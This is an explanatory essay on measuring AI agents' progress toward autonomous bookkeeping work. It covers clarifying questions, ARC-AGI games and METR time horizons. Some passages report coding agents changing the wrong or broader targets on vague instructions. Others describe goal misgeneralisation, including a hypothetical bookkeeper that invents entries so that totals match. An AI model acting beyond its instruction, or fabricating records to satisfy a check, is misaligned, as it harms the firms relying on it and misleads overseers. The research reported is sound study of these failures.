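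Models that asked questions more often didn't always improve more. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and both gained 32 points. On software repair, however, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. The agents' questions were often badly put, most commonly because they combined several questions into one.

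Agents asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions said that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they said the user was very busy. To some extent, agents also asked more when the missing information mattered more. They asked most often about critical omissions with a waiting user (0.99 times per run) and least often about benign ones with a busy user (0.22 times). This roughly matches the decision rule.

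Pu and colleagues noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out, because agents confidently made a wrong assumption. In *AM-Bench*, agents likewise asked about an ambiguous result less than half as often as about a missing one, though they succeeded more often when the result was ambiguous.

The categories depend on the agents that Pu and colleagues used to define them, all of which are about a year old. A stronger agent might find in the files what these agents could only have learned by asking, so an omission classed as critical may be benign for the stronger agent. That would count as progress towards the milestone, provided the agent found the answer rather than guessed it.

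### Guessing which thing to change

An agent's wrong guess may only waste some time, as with a report, but it can cause lasting damage if the agent deletes the wrong database. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such risks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They built 69 tasks around documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools, and wrote each task in 32 ways, giving 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. For each task, the computer environment and the correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

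Agents' behaviour depended most on how clearly the instruction identified its target. When the instruction named the target exactly and the agent acted, the agent did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest wordings, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of cases the agent changed something it shouldn't have. An unclear action lowered correct behaviour less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, as agents could often infer the action when they knew the target.

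Under the decision rule, an agent should act less readily when a mistake would do more harm. These agents acted about as often when the damage could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The higher stakes were only implied, for instance by a mention of a live system, whereas the prompt in Pu and colleagues' test stated that the user was busy. The agents seem to have recognised a downside when the prompt spelled it out, but not to have inferred one.

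How often an agent asked also depended on its harness, the software it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option.

The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. They went too far most often where one setting controlled many things. For the bookkeeper, this is like changing a tax rule that applies to every invoice when only one invoice was wrong.

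These rates probably overstate the danger from the best current agents in normal use, because the models were small or are no longer the newest, and the researchers had switched off human approval of each action. But approval may be a weak safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

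An agent given a complete instruction may still pursue the wrong goal, because training can also leave the goal underspecified. The best-known example is the game mentioned earlier, in which an agent ran past a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses it to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

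In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles, and it earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so nothing favoured the intended goal over the simpler one. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Varied levels had not been enough because the agent needed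 some in which the two goals led to different places.

A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent of the same kind got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

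Language models can make the same kind of mistake, including about when to ask questions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave an older model, Gopher, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the right response was to ask the user for each number. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted the goal of always asking something first equally as well as the goal of asking for whatever is unknown. Developers who want the bookkeeper to ask good questions should therefore also train it on assignments that have no gaps.

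Under shift, an agent thus needs both competence and the correct goal, and it can have the first without the second. Suppose that in all the bookkeeper's training examples, the accounts were correct whenever the totals matched. It might then learn to make totals match. At a firm with missing invoices, it could invent an entry to cover the difference, and greater skill would only make the entry more convincing. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had learned to follow an expert partner through a series of targets. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the targets in the wrong order, the agent still followed skilfully and steadily lost points, whereas an agent moving at random would have lost almost none.

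To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a goal or a fixed set of reactions better explains the agent's path. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that got stuck. This calculation is impractical for large systems. A simpler check is to state the intended goal, as Singh and colleagues did with changes in the environment. If the bookkeeper finds the missing invoices after being told to explain every difference, it already had the skill but was using it for the wrong purpose.

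## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

Some tasks come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. These tasks help measure how fast a system learns, because it can't solve them by recalling a procedure. The best-known tests of this kind are based on a definition of intelligence that predates today's models.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

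In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A rating at chess or Go measures one skill, and developers can raise it with more training data or more built-in knowledge, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the proposal, points out. Chollet wanted a measure that developers couldn't inflate in this way. Slightly simplified, his formula is

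intelligence = average over tasks of [ w · θ · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that the system reaches on a task, and w is a weight for how much that skill is worth.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that the simplest solution to the training examples doesn't supply.
- P stands for priors, meaning how much of the solution the system already had before it started learning the task.
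- E stands for experience, meaning how much relevant information the system took in while learning.

The full version also averages over the different series of examples that a system might learn from.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both have priors worth 0.1, but the first needs experience worth 0.3 and the second needs experience worth 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the second a ratio of 0.6/1.0, or 0.6.

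Skill that comes from large amounts of training data adds little to the score. The data increase E, which lowers the ratio. If they also cover every situation in the test, the simplest solution to the training examples works in the test too, so GD falls to zero and the skill adds nothing.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method can find those. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A good test should rely on priors that everyone shares, allow little experience, and require a lot of generalisation.

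One speaker in the dialogue doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That narrower claim is enough for the milestone. When a firm changes its software, how quickly its AI bookkeeper learns the new software matters a great deal. Until then, the firm has little reason to care how the bookkeeper acquired its skills.

### Two sets of puzzles

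Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, which keeps P similar for everyone. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which keeps E small, and GD is high because no two puzzles share a rule.

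People find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress on the puzzles for years, even as they improved at most other tasks. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, and at the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made a breakthrough.

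ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the earlier set. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. A year later, the news site The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish good systems from better ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that run offline, and that the best scored 91.25%.

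The tests' designers doubt that these scores mean what they would have meant in 2019. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a shortcut in which a developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the answers automatically and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data contains puzzles similar to any test puzzle. The model then hardly needs to adapt to the private puzzles, even though they are still secret.

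The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as digits, and 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta only by the test's own convention. The prompt did not mention the test's name or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, but it could have picked up the colour code from years of online discussion without practising on millions of imitations. So the slip shows that the model was familiar with the test, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity. A result from the 2026 competition is better evidence that preparation can raise scores substantially. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public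 leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The network is a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, yet it did better than the 2025 winner.

### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that an in-house studio invented for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time by pressing one of up to five keys, pressing an undo button or clicking a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

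The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. A player must press keys, see what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism. Later levels add more mechanisms and require the player to combine them.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go". Two games count as too similar if a single program that solves both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. The designers rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. To hinder dense coverage, they published only 25 of the games and made the 110 private ones harder and deliberately different. Models from the big companies play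 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and the other 55 are for the competition.

To find out how people do, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had no training, received the same information as the models, and could try each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level.

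The foundation therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Altogether, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### How the score works

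Action efficiency is how few actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a is the number that the model took. The model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

If people need 20 actions and the model needs 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. At 25 actions it would score 64%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that reaches the solution through long trial and error gets very little credit. A model that beats the human baseline scores slightly more than 100% for that level, up to a cap of 115%, which can offset a weaker score on another level. Only moves in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

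Later levels carry more weight. The score for a game is

Σ l · S_l / Σ l

where l is the number of the level and S_l is zero for any level that the model didn't complete. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. A further cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. A model that completes only the first five levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%. The final result is the average over all games.

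To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would still score (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that scores lower must have left some levels unfinished.

A score of 100% is also a higher standard than it sounds, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

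### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The scores below are for the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal software, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a company has built for its own model.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
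| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal is the source of the figure for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the standard harness. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had put that model's score at 79% in November.

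In March the models made little progress in the games. By the arithmetic above, Claude Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. GPT-6 Astra's result six months later was a huge advance, though smaller than many headlines implied. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

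Astra also learned the games quickly. In its run at maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The leading models tend either not to understand a game at all or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, with even an AI that solved a game needing far more exploration than a person.

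Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It described each game in a compact private notation that recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate test, the foundation let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes and added rules for combat and moving patrols. It then wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, which gave it a systematic way to notice when an assumption had failed.

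The comparison with people is imperfect because the baseline shows how they usually play, and they could probably use fewer actions if they tried. The foundation paid its players $5 for each game they finished, so they had no reason to save actions. In a 90-minute session, pressing a key to see what happens is also often easier than thinking it through.

Action counts also don't measure cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus any bonus. A firm choosing between a person and a system would care about this difference, although the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

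### The model or the test?

With the same weights, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. OpenAI had pointed out this effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old history, used compaction to summarise it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

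ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. By September it was publishing both kinds of result. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra covered six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
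| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it probably used much of its reasoning to work out again what it had understood a few moves earlier.

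This explanation fits the odd result in the bottom row, where Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. The harness keeps a model's visible replies but deletes its private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned more in its reply, which it could reread on the next turn. This is a guess, because the foundation doesn't report the cause.

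There are good reasons to blame the test. The adapter contains no information about the games and works the same way for any other task. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's thoughts puts the model at a disadvantage. OpenAI also trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it.

The foundation keeps the standard harness because it believes a truly general system should manage with it. The model sees everything it needs to solve the game and can save anything by writing it down. With this same minimal software, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. Part of the gap between harnesses therefore reflects how well a model chooses what to write down.

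The milestone's rules allow the adapter because developers don't have to rebuild it for each new job. Scores with the adapter are therefore the better measure of whether these systems can learn an unfamiliar game. But the standard harness tests, on a small scale, the note-taking that an agent needs when it works for months.

The foundation hired researchers to develop game-specific harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and play well when someone supplied the right strategy, but that strategy didn't carry over to the other game.

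More general methods do better. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they observed and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99% in July, when the best score on the standard harness was 7.8%. But this was on the public games, which official rankings exclude because designers can study them in advance. Zeng and colleagues also used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

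*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card and no internet access. Its agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. It doesn't train on the test games. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, whose system won the competition with 72.56%, found at an earlier stage that hand-made tools lowered its results, and credited its gains to better models and the ability to process images. These teams spent months preparing systems for this one kind of game, so their scores are less informative about general learning than those of a model that nobody prepared for it.

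### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and real progress towards generalisation, but doesn't regard it as proof of human-level general intelligence. It had said at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that. The games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

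Determinism makes learning much easier. If a key always has the same effect, a system can learn from a single trial that it moves a block to the left. By contrast, a bookkeeper who sees a supplier pay late once can't tell whether this is a habit or an accident, and may need months of records to find out.

For the milestone, the games test whether a system can handle new situations and an unstated goal without task-specific fine-tuning. The player can't ask anyone about the goal, but every game has exactly one right answer, and the player finds out on reaching it. By contrast, when a controller asks for "the usual reports", the agent may never learn that it failed to deliver what the controller wanted. The games also have no forbidden actions comparable to changing February's figures, and a player can undo a move or restart the level.

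The games don't test the two remaining conditions. New mechanisms appear from level to level, but a rule that worked doesn't stop working without warning, unlike in the tests of changed environments. Most people's attempts lasted less than ten minutes, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system would stay reliable for months.

### Is reasoning still tied to domain knowledge?

The paper that introduced the games also argued that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work in a field if the underlying model contained enough knowledge of the field and the field offered exact feedback on whether an answer was correct. Programming met both requirements, which would explain why coding agents improved so quickly. The models' reasoning seemed tied to their knowledge of each field, whereas people can reason well about things they know little about.

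In March the games seemed to confirm this, since models that wrote excellent software could hardly finish a level of an unfamiliar game. Astra's result in September is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim, because the games contain almost no knowledge from any field and only a small group had seen the private ones.

Defenders of the claim could reply that developers may have trained on huge numbers of imitation games. This is possible, because a program can generate such games and check the solutions, and the 25 public games show the style. The foundation suspects the same shortcut with the earlier puzzles. However, ARC Prize's analysis of Astra mentions no sign of it like Gemini's colour code. Imitations of the public games would also be less useful here than with the earlier puzzles, because the private games use largely different mechanisms. A model that learned from them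 how to investigate any small game would have acquired a fairly general ability, even if it needed a great deal of data. Under Chollet's formula it would deserve less credit than a person, who needs much less experience, but under the milestone's definition it would count in full, as general training.

Another reply is that Astra was still relying on a familiar domain, because it translated the games into something like computer code, and models know programming better than almost any other subject. That may well be how it succeeded, but people also cope with new problems by describing them in familiar terms. If every success is taken as proof that the model already knew the domain, no result could count against the claim that models succeed only in familiar domains.

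The part about feedback has held up better. A game shows when a level is complete, so a model can keep trying guesses until one works, as long as it doesn't use too many actions. Bookkeeping rarely provides such a signal, and Astra's score doesn't show that it could learn as well without one.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will focus it on tasks that call for new ideas. A small change to the existing games could test how much AI systems depend on feedback. The games would stop announcing when a level was complete, and the player would have to declare that it had won, with a wrong declaration counting as a failure. People could play the same version to show how much they depend on the announcement too.

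## Measuring the ability on realistic work

Games without instructions show how quickly a system learns, but not how much of a person's job it could do. The best-known attempt to measure that is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR's tasks are much closer to real work than the games, though its own researchers consider them tidier than most jobs.

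### From human hours to a time horizon

Most tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get nearly everything right. Kwa, West and colleagues wanted a scale that would cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and the leading models of 2025, so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) they rated the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

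The shortest of METR's 170 tasks take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Converting a data file by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR got these times by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and recording more than 800 attempts. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

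Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the predicted success rate is one half.

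If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts 80% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on fifty-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Its 98% horizon would be only about six and a half minutes.

The curve is unreliable that far from its centre. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones. Even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% figure, since only two parameters describe the whole curve. Yet the same author points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Bookkeeping often seems to be such work.

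A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for ten hours, as people often assume, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could use the model much more safely than the average suggests.

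Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every 207 days.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with criteria that a computer can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These choices make the comparison with people fair but remove most of what the milestone requires, including an unstated goal and later work that depends on what the system has learned.

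The people in the comparison are also newcomers, who get the same instructions as the model and know little or nothing about the project beforehand. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by having contractors work on real issues in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for a model with a ten-hour horizon, that horizon would correspond to between 33 minutes and two hours of an insider's work. These shorter times are more relevant to a firm deciding whether to replace its experienced bookkeeper.

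Horizons also vary greatly between fields. The METR author's note reports that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models had poor vision. That was in 2025, and vision has improved since, but much accounting software can only be used through the screen. A longer or more valuable job also isn't always harder for a model. On one set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the METR author doesn't know why.

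METR counts a task as long only if nobody could split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A year of bookkeeping doesn't fit this scale, because much of it is a series of short jobs, but mistakes and instructions carry over from one to the next. A model could have a horizon long enough for each monthly close and still do badly over the year.

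### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed five general differences between their tasks and real ones. A computer does all the scoring, which discourages open-ended tasks. No other agents take part. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

They divided these differences into 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, whether it limits some resource and whether its environment changes on its own, and counted how many applied to each task that takes people a minute or more. The mean was 3.2. The bookkeeper's month would probably score much higher, because the software changes without warning, the work involves dealing with a controller and suppliers, and a payment may be impossible to recall.

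The 2025 models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half. But Kwa and colleagues found that success was rising at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one.

They also examined a sample of failed runs and found that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later model, even though o1 was attempting harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

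If the rates of improvement are similar, messiness only delays progress. For example, if a model's horizon on messy work is an eighth of its horizon on tidy work, three doublings would bring it up to the current tidy horizon. That would take about 20 months at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured. However, METR's tasks had a mean messiness score of 3.2, so even the messier half was fairly tidy. The similar trends are good evidence about moderately messy software tasks, but they don't show what happens in a job to which ten or twelve of the messiness factors apply.

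### How far to trust the graph

Witkin thinks the results on the messier half should have been METR's headline result, since those tasks are the most realistic. He also argues that the graph shows almost nothing, because the human times are unreliable. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its staff's professional network, and the human time for a typical task in the main set is based on only about three successful attempts. METR also paid by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most people had a reason to work slowly. In addition, about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

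METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but the paper's author concedes much of this in a note. The note puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the author says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He instead defends the long-run growth rate, arguing that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even large errors in the human completion times should hardly change how fast the horizon doubles.

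Witkin anticipated this defence. He argues that if real experts would speed up more on long tasks than on short ones, then the graph overstates both the difference in length between those tasks and the rate of progress.

A reanalysis in November 2026 supports Witkin on the size of the horizons and METR on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Witkin expects this correction to lower them. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling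 time.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the set to 228 tasks and increases the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the shape of the fitted curve makes a steady trend almost inevitable, because solving a single extra task can be enough to continue it. This was a bigger problem when the set had few long tasks.

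Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

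*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, based on work inside AI companies. It compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research tasks. The benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, but others had extrapolated these from models' general benchmark scores, and METR had not measured them directly. Part of the gap could also come from context, if the companies' task lengths reflect how long their own experienced staff would take. In METR's code, that effect alone was a factor of 5 to 18. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that a firm can hand over to AI.

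### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold per year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the rate in the original paper. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

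Models do less well on tasks that need judgement and give no fast, clear feedback. Kinniment and colleagues included two such tasks that are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

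"Not useful" is a coarse verdict, since it could describe a hopeless design or one that needed another day's work. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so the result would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs pass the same graders. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the update doesn't give a doubling time for judgement to compare with the 3.6 months for checkable work.

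One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has made a similar guess about why agents do better on the software test MirrorCode than on METR's main set of tasks. MirrorCode's tasks come with precise specifications, and AI companies may already train on similar ones.

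The evidence for this explanation is still thin. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple, measurable properties that predict which tasks are hard for models, and found little or no support for any of them. The analyst attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method. For now, whether a computer can check the result is a plausible guide to what models do well, but a firm shouldn't use it as a rule.

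### A test for the milestone

A better test could keep METR's comparison with people but change most of the rest. For example, testers could create 20 simulated firms, each with a controller, suppliers, bank accounts and a month of bookkeeping work.

Evaluators should invent the firms after developers finish training the model, and keep them private. Public solutions make METR's scores hard to interpret, because nobody can tell how much a model remembered. New firms remove that doubt, as long as they aren't copies of old ones with different names.

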